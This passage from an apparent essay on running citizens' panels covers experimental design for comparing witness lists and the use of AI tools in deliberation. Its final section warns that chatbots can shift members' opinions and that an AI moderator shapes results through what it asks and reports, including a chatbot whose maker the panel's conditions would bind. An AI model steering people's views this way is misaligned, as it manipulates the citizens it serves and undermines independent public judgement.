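If every panel on list A showed higher support than every panel on list B, that would be strong evidence that the choice of witnesses had largely determined the verdict, because a complete split in either direction would happen only about 3% of the time if the lists made no difference. The government should not then present either majority as the considered view of the public. If support instead ranged from 30% to 75% among the panels on each list, the discussions or the mix of members would probably matter more than the witnesses.

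Similar averages would be less conclusive. If panels hearing the same list varied as much as Canada's forums did, four panels per list would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 50 percentage points or more. Even if panels varied only because of who happened to be in each room, the difference would have to be at least about 24 points. The shared briefing might also have shaped everyone's views before the witnesses arrived, as the videos may have done in Nesta's workshops. A larger experiment could also vary the briefing.

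Once the separate votes are public, the eight panels meet to write a joint report, much as Carson, with hindsight, would have arranged it in South Australia. The report should list the conditions that most members of every panel supported, because that support is the least likely to depend on which speakers a panel heard.

### AI as an assistant and as a persuader

Organisers will be tempted to use AI to cut the cost of running the panel. Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish tools that strengthen people's own reasoning from tools that replace it. Their examples of the first kind include translation, turning dense briefings into podcasts or videos, and sorting members' questions for the experts. They warn against AI that presents ready-made conclusions or weighs competing views for members. Weighing those views is the panel's main task when experts disagree.

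Existential Hope's *Supercooperation*, an account of a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, describes an assembly in which 50 randomly chosen residents considered climate policy while AI sorted and summarised comments from other citizens. Workshop participants generally thought that AI worked best in narrow supporting roles like this. Some warned that an AI moderator has real power over the result, because it determines what to ask, what to remember and how to report what people said. The most widely supported statement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives.

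Sorting questions can change what members learn. At the British climate assembly, a question about a "runaway greenhouse effect" received a one-word answer that may have missed the questioner's point. The same could happen if software merged ten differently worded questions about losing control of AI into one, so a person should check the merged list and members should be able to restore their original wording.

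Persuasion is a bigger hazard, because experiments have shown that conversations with chatbots can shift people's opinions. A member who discussed the remit question with a chatbot at home would in effect be hearing extra testimony, with nobody there to challenge it. The panel's conditions would probably also bind the company that made the chatbot.

Organisers can't stop members using chatbots between weekends, but they can ask them not to discuss the verdict with one and to report it if they do. For the sessions, organisers could provide a search tool that finds what a witness said and shows the passage in the transcript, without summarising or recommending anything. Limiting chatbot use also protects the comparison between witness lists. If members of all eight panels consulted the same chatbot, the panels might agree because of its influence, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence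 than agreement among eight independent panels.
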